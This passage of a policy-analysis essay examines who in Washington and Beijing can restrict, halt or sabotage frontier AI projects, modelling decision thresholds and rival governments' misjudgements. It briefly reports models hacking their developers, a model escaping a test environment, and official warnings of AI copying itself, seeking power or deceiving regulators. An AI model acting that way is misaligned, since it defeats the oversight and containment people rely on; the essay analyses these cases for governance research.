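Two clauses in the order made that possible. Section 3's ban on a mandatory licence applies only to powers that someone might read into that section. Section 5 leaves departments' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce could already control exports. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also warned clients that the order was voluntary in form but set up classified benchmarks and a review period before release. So Sacks had reason to fear a licensing system, although it arrived by a different route than he had warned about.

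### Commerce takes two models offline

Around 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government barred foreign nationals from using the company's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for everyone, days after launching them.

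The warning probably began with Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, which had done research on Fable. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent has no formal responsibility for AI testing, but banks and infrastructure companies trusted him. The restriction thus seems to have rested on a business partner's research, which reached the government through Bessent. Another official, whom colleagues had recently regarded as out of favour, then signed the restriction into effect.

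Outside experts disputed the research. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of it and found no risks that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, didn't share. He told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the restriction had a factual basis. He works for an AI security company, so he isn't disinterested. But O'Brien reports that a broad group of technology experts also objected; the objections had no immediate effect.

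On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". He allowed Mythos 5 to return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as a safer version of Mythos for general users, was still offline that day.

This sequence suggests that the officials were more worried about hackers than about the models escaping human control. If they had feared a loss of control, the more powerful model should have come back last. Letting trusted defenders use it while keeping the weaker one from the public made sense as a precaution against hackers.

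### The government chooses the customers

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day, at first only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at attacking, and did not cross the company's risk threshold. The company acknowledged that it might have missed some risks, especially when people combined the model with other tools. It also said this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default.

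OpenAI's published threshold was therefore a poor guide to what happened to Sol. The administration asked for a limited release, and OpenAI agreed two days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since a competitor had just lost two models because of a letter. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

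The arrangement soon broadened. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cites a CNBC report of 17 July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most sensitive models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. Within about three months, the decision about who could use these models had moved from the developers to the government without a new law.

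Also in July, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after hacks by their models. This was the year's clearest halt over fear of what AI might do on its own, and apparently no one in government ordered it.

### An unpublished framework and an unworried president

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review, so it was due on 1 August. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on growing concern about the threats from AI. The NSA's tests are classified, so the public doesn't know what a model must be able to do before the government steps in. The companies may know more, because the order allows officials to share assessments with them.

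By then the heads of several leading developers were calling for a slower pace. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump, in Ireland on 13 September, blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". "Whoever wins AI wins," he added. Sacks said that if the developers thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow themselves down. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, agreed that they didn't need Congress for that.

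That advice doesn't help a developer that would slow down only if its competitors did too.

Trump's officials were less relaxed about AI than he was. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported on 17 September that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to discuss possible guardrails. Later that month Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies and announced a voluntary accord under which the companies would largely police themselves.

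The accord was close to what Trump already believed, with small concessions to the people who worked for him. An analyst who had only the Irish speech would have been right that he would reject compulsory rules, but wrong to conclude nothing would happen. One who knew only about the meetings might have expected a much stronger agreement.

### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office (AP, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force reports to the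 president and his chief of staff, a post that changed hands in November.

The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to work out what the federal government should be responsible for. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the group's purpose was to keep America ahead in superintelligence and put the American people's interests first (quoted in Political Wire, *New AI Czar Unveils Goals*, 2026). According to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), it is also meant to prevent "overregulation". Kupor told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that fixed rules could have unintended consequences and that everyone in the administration agreed on the need to win.

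The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study covers cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". That last topic is the first official assignment in this sequence of decisions that comes close to loss of control. But Sacks, one of the leading opponents of new rules, was co-leading the council in June. If he still has that role when it reports, he will help write the government's main judgment on whether people can control AI.

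At a meeting on 3 December, the task force's leaders and the six companies that had signed the September accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) set deadlines for four of its main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also have January deadlines for control standards and reviews by their boards, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) reports that there is no penalty for being late.

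None of these steps sets a level of capability at which anyone must stop, but they could still matter indirectly. Kupor and other officials argue that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, which Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, knows well. A director who has read an auditor's warning may find it harder to approve a training run. In that case, the government would have lowered some companies' thresholds without setting its own.

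### The camps

Sacks and his allies want no new rules. He told ministers from the G20 countries in September that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI. Officials were still debating a new regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers, and Sacks opposed it. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council represented similar views inside the White House. Michael moved closer to this camp between May and October.

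Bessent and Wiles encouraged limited oversight, mainly through voluntary reviews. One insider described Wiles as "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road". Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and he clashed with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

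The Commerce Department holds most of the legal powers, including export controls and the testing centre. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios, has few. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) quotes a source who described the White House office as a shop of "thinkers". A spokesperson called the reported rift fake news, and Kratsios insisted that everyone was on one team. The two offices may well have got on better than the sources claimed, but their legal powers would still differ. By October Commerce was running the voluntary reviews and had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although the June order had given the lead to other departments.

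The camps disagree about what rules would cost, whom to trust with testing and how seriously to take hackers. No one in any camp has publicly said at what level of capability control would fail. An analyst can therefore rank the camps by how strictly they would regulate AI, but not by their danger thresholds. Someone who opposes a new regulator might still want to halt a model that had started copying itself.

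### Who decided, and on whose estimate

| Act | Who decided | Estimate relied on | Estimate overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: limits on Mythos | Anthropic | Its own: hackers could misuse the model | None known |
| Spring: block on wider Mythos access | White House | Officials' fears for national security | Anthropic's |
| 21 May: order postponed | Trump | Sacks's: testing would become a licence | That of the officials who drafted it; Anthropic's; OpenAI's |
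| 2 June: order signed | Trump | Officials' fears of cyberattacks | In part, Sacks's |
| About 12 June: export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lutnick, with Trump's backing | Probably Amazon's | Anthropic's |
| 26 June: controls partly lifted | Lutnick | Commerce's: Anthropic had made progress | Anthropic's, on Fable 5 |
| 26 June: GPT-5.6 Sol limited to about 20 customers | OpenAI, at the administration's request | The administration's | OpenAI's: the model was below its risk threshold |
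| July: training paused after hacks | OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own | None known |
| July: approval of partner lists | White House | The administration's | The developers' |
| August: review framework finished | White House | Not public | Not public |
| September: voluntary accord | Trump and six companies | Trump's: compulsory rules would cost the lead | That of developers who wanted a common slowdown |
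| October: task force | Trump | Not yet settled | That of people who wanted rules at once |
| 3 December: deadlines for the accord | Task force and six companies | Officials': audits and boards can manage the risk | That of people who wanted binding rules |

### Which decision rule fits

The record eliminates two of the four decision rules. If everyone had to agree, Commerce could not have taken Anthropic's models offline over the company's objections. If a majority decided, the May draft would have gone through, because most of the officials who had worked on it and both of the companies most affected supported it.

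Rule by one person, Trump, fits better. He stopped the May order after a few phone calls, signed the June one, and can veto what Congress passes. But Anthropic restricted Mythos before he did anything, and two companies paused training without him. The export controls are harder to classify because Lutnick signed the letter after Amazon had approached Bessent, yet O'Brien calls the restriction a Trump directive. Trump may have approved it in advance or let it stand afterward.

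The difference matters a great deal for predicting when the government will act, because leaders often accept from a subordinate what they would never have ordered themselves. Krasner would say that it hardly matters, because a commerce secretary who displeased the president would soon be overruled or dismissed, and he would be right about who has the final word.

It helps to give the president two thresholds. Let $p$ be the level of capability at which he would order a restriction on his own initiative, and $a$ the lower level at which he would let someone else's restriction stand. Let $c$ be the level at which Commerce would want to act, and $d$ the level at which the developer would restrict its own model. The threshold for restricting that model is then

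$$T=\min\{\,d,\;\;p,\;\;\max(c,a)\,\}.$$

The developer can act alone, the president can act alone, and Commerce can act if the president tolerates it. Suppose $d$ is 75, $p$ is 80, $c$ is 60 and $a$ is 55. The state restricts the model at 60. An analyst who judged the president's views perfectly from his speeches, but believed that he alone decides, would have predicted 80. If the president became less tolerant and $a$ rose to 70, the state would act at 70, even though nobody at Commerce had changed their mind. If $a$ rose to 78, the developer would act first, at 75.

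This rule fits the spring and summer fairly well. Anthropic had the lowest threshold for Mythos in April. Commerce's threshold was lower than Anthropic's for Fable 5, and the administration's was lower than OpenAI's for Sol. The May draft failed because Trump would not tolerate it, but he allowed a milder version to pass.

The level he tolerates seems to depend on how many companies a measure affects. In 2026 he accepted a ban on one company's models and government control over lists of customers, both much harsher than voluntary testing, but he refused a 90-day review that could have covered every developer. This is a guess based on only one clear refusal, but it would explain why the administration has preferred letters and requests to general rules.

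The formula covers restrictions on release. Fewer groups can halt training, and it is less certain which ones can. Companies can stop their own projects. Congress could pass a law, and several bills would create a power to halt training. The administration can also make a request, as it did over the encryption research, but developers may refuse. Nobody has tested whether the president could force an unwilling company to stop training a model. The year's decisions provide no evidence about an attack on a foreign project, and Commerce would have no obvious role in one.

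### Hackers and runaway models

Eight of the thirteen decisions in the table mainly concerned hacking. Only the companies' pause in July was clearly a response to models acting against people's wishes. The task force's work and the accord also deal with the control of models, but so far only through studies, audits and promises.

The imbalance has ordinary causes. Testers can measure hacking fairly well, and banks and power companies can see that they might be victims and complain to a cabinet secretary. No similar group exists to complain about loss of control, so a warning would have to come from the developers or their safety teams, and Sacks's allies already suspect the large companies of using safety warnings to get rules that favour them.

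A restriction aimed at hackers could still accidentally slow a dangerous project by reducing its revenue or keeping staff who are foreign nationals from using the model. But most of the 2026 measures did not restrict a company's internal use of its own models.

For loss of control, the United States currently relies mostly on its developers. To estimate the country's effective threshold for a halt, an analyst should first find out which frontier developer is least worried, and at what level of danger it would stop even if its competitors already had. The analyst should next estimate the level at which Trump would order a halt. His September remarks suggest that it is high, but he was talking about warnings in general. He has not had to respond in public to a specific model that both the NSA and the model's developer said they could not control.

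### Courts and state governments

Judges and state officials can also stop a project, or prevent the federal government from stopping one. Anthropic could have challenged the June export controls in court, as it had challenged the Pentagon's label. A court that suspended such an order would raise the country's threshold for restricting a model, whatever the president and the Commerce Department believed.

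States mostly push the other way. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. The administration wants fewer such laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal funds (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025). The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

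If a state's law allows it, its attorney general and a judge could also act together to halt or restrict a model without the president's permission. One state's ruling could affect people well beyond its borders. When the June controls barred only foreign nationals, Anthropic withdrew its models from Americans too, and a company that had to exclude Californians might likewise withdraw its models from people in other states.

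Courts are usually slow, however. Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's label was still unresolved in late June, months after the dispute began, while Lutnick's letter had removed two models from the market within days of their launch. If a group needs six months to act, the developer may already have replaced the model the group wanted to stop with a stronger one.

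## Applying the method to China

Leaks, lawsuits and podcasts made it fairly easy to trace who overruled whom in Washington. Chinese officials rarely argue in public, so an analyst studying China has to rely more on who holds which legal powers, on official documents, and on the order in which ideas appear in them.

### Who could halt, restrict or attack

| | Halt training | Restrict release | Attack a foreign project |
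|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and the Party's top leadership | Can order it | Can order it | Can order it |
| Cyberspace Administration | Informally | Yes | No |
| Planning, industry and science ministries | Slowly, by withholding support | Together with the Cyberspace Administration | No |
| Ministry of State Security | By investigating the people involved | By objecting on security grounds | Covertly, probably with approval |
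| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | No obvious power over private companies | No obvious power | On the leadership's orders |
| Developers | Their own projects | Their own models | No |

Xi leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, and no court or legislature could overrule him. Below him, the body that matters most for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC can act quickly. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app DiDi, days after the company sold shares in New York.

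The CAC's formal powers over AI mostly concern public release. Under rules it issued with six other bodies in 2023, a developer must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a dangerous model and run it internally without breaking the rules, much as in the United States.

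In Tsebelis's terms, the status quo is that training continues and a public release waits for permission. Suppose the security ministry would block a release at 50 on the earlier scale of AI capability, the CAC at 60 and the industry ministry at 80. Suppose also that Xi would order a restriction or a halt on his own initiative at 75, and would overrule a subordinate's objection below 55. If each of the three bodies can hold up a release, China restricts the model at 55. Training continues to 75 unless the developer stops first.

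However, regulators may not know when to use this power. One writer in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) observes that the government doesn't seem to check new models for dangerous hacking or biological abilities. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, admits in a state media report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), that China urgently needs regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails.

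The ministries can deny a project money or computing power, but they and local governments mostly compete to support AI. Lawfare describes Chinese cities offering rewards for AI development, including vouchers for computing power in Beijing. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, can stop a project without an AI law by investigating and detaining the people who run it.

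The PLA answers to a commission that Xi chairs, and diplomats often speak for China on military AI. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn to do more than people expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China gives up little with this definition. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, note that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. As in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the issue is control over weapons, not over the AI system itself.

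### What Xi and the regulators have said

Xi gave his most important speech on AI in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference. The event also marked the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to ensure "that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

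Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, believes the speech was the first known time Xi mentioned loss of control as a danger specific to AI. He had raised it in January at a Politburo study session, but about future technologies in general. In the speech, Xi did not specify a level of capability or a consequence for reaching one. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with speed and stability, which most officials could read as support for their own policy.

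The CAC's experts had written about the danger earlier and in more detail. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how the danger appears in the national safety frameworks produced by TC260, a standards committee guided by the CAC. In 2024 the committee wrote that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In 2025 it added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle.

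TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out in September 2026, two months after Xi's speech. The framework says that AI is already showing a self-accelerating trend through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their control. But it also calls promoting innovation and development the first priority.

The framework isn't binding. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reprinted state television interview, the law professor Wen Yuheng says regulators can still judge companies against it. The CAC and other regulators issued more specific guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. These require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and give users the final say over an agent's decisions.

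### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控). The Center for American Progress, citing Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that the term has many definitions in China. Other Chinese and Western sources show how widely these definitions differ.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese literature. It distinguishes between a machine no longer following its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. Either can happen without the other. A chatbot may ignore its instructions while people can still switch it off, and an obedient system may become so important to hospitals and power grids that nobody dares switch it off.

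Official usage is even broader. The May guidelines list "operational loss of control" as an ordinary engineering problem, alongside data poisoning and software flaws. But an expert commentary on the CAC's website refers to AI breaking loose and threatening human survival. Arcesati adds that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

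Political control affects what regulators test for. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that standards issued in the name of AI safety also made the Party's control of information part of technical practice. A regulator could sincerely report that a model had failed its safety test because it discussed a forbidden subject. An analyst would be badly wrong to count that report as evidence of a low danger threshold.

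Differences in vocabulary can also hide agreement. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) reports Qian's argument that many in the West underestimate China's progress on recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. A search for the American phrase could therefore miss both the research and any official worry about it.

### Scientists, companies and the dispute over open models

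Chinese scientists warn both domestic and foreign audiences of catastrophe. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the assumption that China has no such debate "quite silly" and cites Zhang Bo, a senior AI researcher at Tsinghua, among other examples. Scientists from China and the West have also agreed on red lines in a series of private dialogues. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, mention two of them, which concern AI that copies itself autonomously and AI that deceives its regulators.

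The 2024 framework also mentions self-copying, so self-copying is the capability most likely to alarm both Chinese scientists and regulators. But the regulators have not promised to order a halt, which the scientists have no power to do themselves.

The scientists have had some success. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research bodies, as a victory for a group that had long warned about catastrophic risks. It also notes a tension between the group's work and China's focus on development. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

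Chinese companies differ in how they view AI risks. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, co-wrote a recent company paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks, though he acknowledged the need for balance. If many executives think like Xu, they won't know their own thresholds until they are close to reaching them.

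China also has a counterpart to the American safety frameworks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with the head of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, refers to a risk management framework for frontier models that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Lab. The framework alone doesn't bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Z.ai, another leading developer, signed the safety pledges that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

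The most visible policy dispute concerns open-weight models, which developers publish so that anyone can download, modify and run them. Xi praised openness in his Shanghai speech. Open models help China gain users abroad, and defenders can inspect them. Hugging Face used one from Z.ai to investigate the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful. But ten days before Xi's speech, according to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another DigiChina contributor, expects stricter rules on release and expects training costs to give companies a reason to keep their models closed. Alibaba has already closed some Qwen models.

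Nobody can recall an openly released model once thousands of people have copied it, so a state that allows open release has to restrict a model before publication, when it knows least about what the model can do. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, apparently without close official scrutiny. In August the model got round the restrictions of a test environment. The Straits Times reports that the environment belonged to the British AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke attributes the finding to the American company Frontier Security. By then the Chinese government could no longer withdraw the model, though it could still punish Moonshot.

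Chinese officials' views on AI danger change with the country's technological and economic position. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how the leadership sees China's technology and economy. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group told DigiChina that decision-makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. If she is right, officials will worry more as the gap with the United States closes, and an estimate of China's threshold from 2024 would then be too high.

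### How much depends on Xi

One-party rule makes it natural to treat the leader's estimate as the state's threshold, and the wording of the documents supports this. The first sentence of Framework 3.0 repeats phrases from Xi's speech almost word for word, and the drafters present their work as a search for answers to four questions he had asked. When the CAC, the ministries and the state media repeat the same phrases about human control, they are mostly quoting Xi. By the earlier calculation for correlated estimates, ten such documents provide little more evidence than one.

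The passage on recursive self-improvement is more informative because it doesn't come from the speech. Someone at the CAC or among its experts thought it was worth adding, and nobody senior removed it.

Ideas also appear to reach Xi from his advisers. The drafters made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, ten months before Xi used the phrase about AI in public. They may have persuaded him, or they may have been following something he had said privately, since outsiders see only summaries of Politburo sessions. The published texts can't settle which happened, but they show that his advisers' estimates deserve study as well as his own.

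Since around 1990, many political scientists have described China as "fragmented authoritarianism", in which ministries and provinces bargain over policies that none of them can impose alone. Xi has since centralised power, but there are still signs of bargaining over AI. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency's announcement, confirms that the CAC drew up its frameworks with research institutes and companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while a new international organisation represents China abroad. Agencies would have little reason to compete like this if they took orders on everything.

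Companies have influence too. Siddiqui and colleagues list several channels, including seats on standards bodies and staff who move between industry and government. According to ChinaTalk, developers talk to regulators regularly and informally. One of its writers points out that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. Xi may therefore base his decision on an estimate from people who would lose from a halt.

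Krasner's view of American presidents probably fits Xi even better, since nobody could safely oppose him once he had decided. His estimate and that of whoever briefs him would probably determine whether China orders a halt or an attack. The CAC and the security ministry may limit releases before he has formed a view.

### Does Beijing fear American laboratories more than its own?

The Center for American Progress infers that the Party probably thinks the greatest danger of an uncontrollable model comes from an American laboratory rushing a release under pressure from competitors and investors. On this view, Beijing believes it has its own companies under control. It would also worry that a rogue system could cause nationwide chaos and threaten the Party's rule.

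Some evidence is consistent with this view. The best-known escapes of 2026 involved American models. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Xu's doubt that Chinese models were advanced enough to be dangerous is also consistent with it.

But Chen was writing about what the American models could do to Chinese networks, so the warning is better evidence that he fears hackers than that he fears a loss of control. The frameworks and the May guidelines place duties on developers in China, which would be odd if officials thought the danger was purely foreign. When Anthropic called for slower development, Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering". A government mainly afraid of an American accident should have welcomed a slowdown by American companies.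 Officials may have rejected this one because they saw it as an attempt to hold China back, so their reaction weakens the inference without refuting it.

The inference is plausible for the security ministry, which focuses on foreign threats, but less so for the CAC, which supervises Chinese companies. It may be true of only one of the agencies.

American models will probably reach any given level of capability first, because the best Chinese models are some months behind. Even if Xi feared both countries' laboratories equally, he would have to decide what to do about an American project before deciding about a Chinese one. He might also have to decide without knowing whether he was looking at an accident. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao warns that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a coordinated attack. If an escaped American model damaged Chinese networks, the people explaining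 it to Xi would probably include Chen's officials, who already describe such models as threats.

### How much silence proves

Wang (2026) attributes the quiet in China's AI debate to "control, not consent". People who disagree with a policy have good reasons to keep quiet. Public enthusiasm is also hard to interpret. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a survey in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. Qian argues there that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

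A short calculation shows how little silence reveals. Let $q$ be the probability, before looking at any evidence, that officials are divided over the danger, and let $v$ be the chance that outsiders would notice such a division. If a united government never looks divided, the probability that officials are divided despite the silence is

$$\frac{(1-v)\,q}{(1-v)\,q+(1-q)}.$$

An analyst who starts with even odds of a division sets $q$ to 0.5. If outsiders notice nine in ten disputes in a capital, silence lowers the probability of a division to about 9 per cent. If they notice only one in ten, silence lowers it to about 47 per cent, so the analyst has learned almost nothing. These values of $v$ are illustrative, but Washington is clearly closer to 0.9 and Beijing to 0.1.

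Chinese officials may all support human control of AI in principle but still have no danger threshold, because they may not have discussed what they would do if a Chinese company reported losing control of an AI system. They might start to disagree only when such a report arrived, and the result could depend on who reached Xi first.

An analyst can be confident that Xi could stop any Chinese project and fairly confident that the CAC could stop most public releases, but should have little confidence about how dangerous a model would have to be before either acted. ChinaTalk's writers, who follow Chinese AI closely and had read the same speech, predicted what Beijing would do if a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. Their estimates of the chance that the state would keep the best version for itself ranged from 10 to 45 per cent. The danger in that case came from the model's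 hacking ability, and Beijing had an American precedent to study. The range should be wider for a model that its own developer could not control.

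## Reading a divided state from outside

Beijing is hard to read because its officials say so little, but a state whose officials all spoke freely would also be hard to read if they disagreed. If the safety team, intelligence agency, military planners, political leader and chief executive from the earlier example all honestly published their thresholds, a foreign government would have five numbers between 50 and 80 but wouldn't know at which of them the project would stop.

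### Five known numbers and an unknown rule

Suppose a rival has studied this state for years. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader decides, which would put the threshold at 75. It gives 20 per cent to the possibility that any one actor can halt the project (50) and 30 per cent to the possibility that all must agree (80). Its expected threshold is

$$E[T]=0.5(75)+0.2(50)+0.3(80)=71.5,$$

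with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_T=\sqrt{0.5(3.5)^2+0.2(21.5)^2+0.3(8.5)^2}\approx 11.$$

The rival is sure that the state won't act at 71.5, because a halt would come either more than 20 points lower or a few points higher. The least likely rule, which lets the safety team stop the project alone, accounts for over three quarters of the variance.

More spying on individual officials would barely help the rival. Suppose its estimate of whichever threshold matters also has an error of 5 points. Combined with the 11-point error from not knowing the rule, the total is $\sqrt{11^2+5^2}$, or about 12. Learning exactly what everyone believes would reduce that from 12 to 11, while learning the rule would reduce it to 5. If the five officials' thresholds were half as far apart, the error from not knowing the rule would also halve, to 5.5 points.

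The rival can also learn by waiting. If the project passes 50 and nobody stops it, the safety team probably can't halt it alone. The other two rules then have probabilities of 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, the expected threshold rises to 76.9, and the standard deviation falls to 2.4. But the rival can learn this way only if it can tell that the project has passed 50, and critics of MAIM doubt that it can. The safety team might also have had the power to halt the project and changed its mind.

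### Attacking too early and waiting too long

A rival that misjudges the threshold can sabotage a project that the state was about to halt anyway, or wait for a halt that nobody in the state can order. Suppose it believes that people would lose control of the AI at 78, and that sabotage before then would work. Let $S$ be the cost of sabotage (mostly the risk of war), $L$ the cost of losing control, and $p$ the probability that the state halts in time by itself. Waiting has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, so sabotage is the better choice only if

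$$S<(1-p)\,L.$$

While the project is below 50, $p$ is 0.7. It falls to 0.625 once the project passes 50, and to zero once it passes 75, because the only rule left is that all must agree. If sabotage is half as bad as losing control, the rival should wait until the project reaches 75 and attack immediately afterwards if it is still running.

That leaves the rival three points in which to act. If its saboteurs need five, it has to choose at 73, when the chance that a halt is coming is still five in eight. A rival that puts $S$ at half of $L$ will wait, while one that puts $S$ at a quarter of $L$ will attack. Both choices are sensible given what the rivals know, but waiting will be wrong three times in eight and attacking will be unnecessary five times in eight.

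### Seeing a plan where there is none

Real governments do worse than this because they rarely consider more than one decision rule. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), found that governments commonly see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. Although they know about the confusion inside their own government, they see only what the rival does and not the confusion behind it.

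In 1962, for example, officers at a Soviet missile battery in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, but Kennedy and his advisers at first treated the attack as an escalation by Moscow. The same day, another American spy plane accidentally strayed over Siberia, and Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that his side could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber.

A rival that makes this mistake about the five actors will be certain that the leader decides, so it will wait calmly until 75. If the project then continues because the chief executive is blocking a halt, the rival will conclude that the leader has seen the danger and chosen to go on. It may well take this for a bid for dominance, which gives even a government that worries little about losing control of AI a reason to attack. The mistake therefore delays the rival's response and then makes it more hostile.

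Jervis worked from diplomatic history and psychology, so an analyst can't learn from his book how often governments make this mistake. Some states also are centralised, so it would be wrong to treat every repetition of Xi's phrases as the result of bargaining.

### The reader is divided too

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's intentions in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany, and the Carter and Reagan administrations facing the Soviet Union. The intelligence services relied mainly on the adversary's military capabilities, which they were good at counting. Leaders relied more on personal impressions, especially from meetings, and on actions that fitted what they already believed. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev's intentions after meeting him several times, while American intelligence analysts still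 focused on Soviet weapons.

With AI, the agencies will mostly count chips, data centres and test scores. These help show how capable a rival's models are, but not when its officials would stop. Trump met Xi three times between May and November 2026 and expects to meet him again in mid-December, so he will have strong impressions of Xi. He could infer something from them about Xi's own threshold, but very little about whether China's internet regulator would block a release first.

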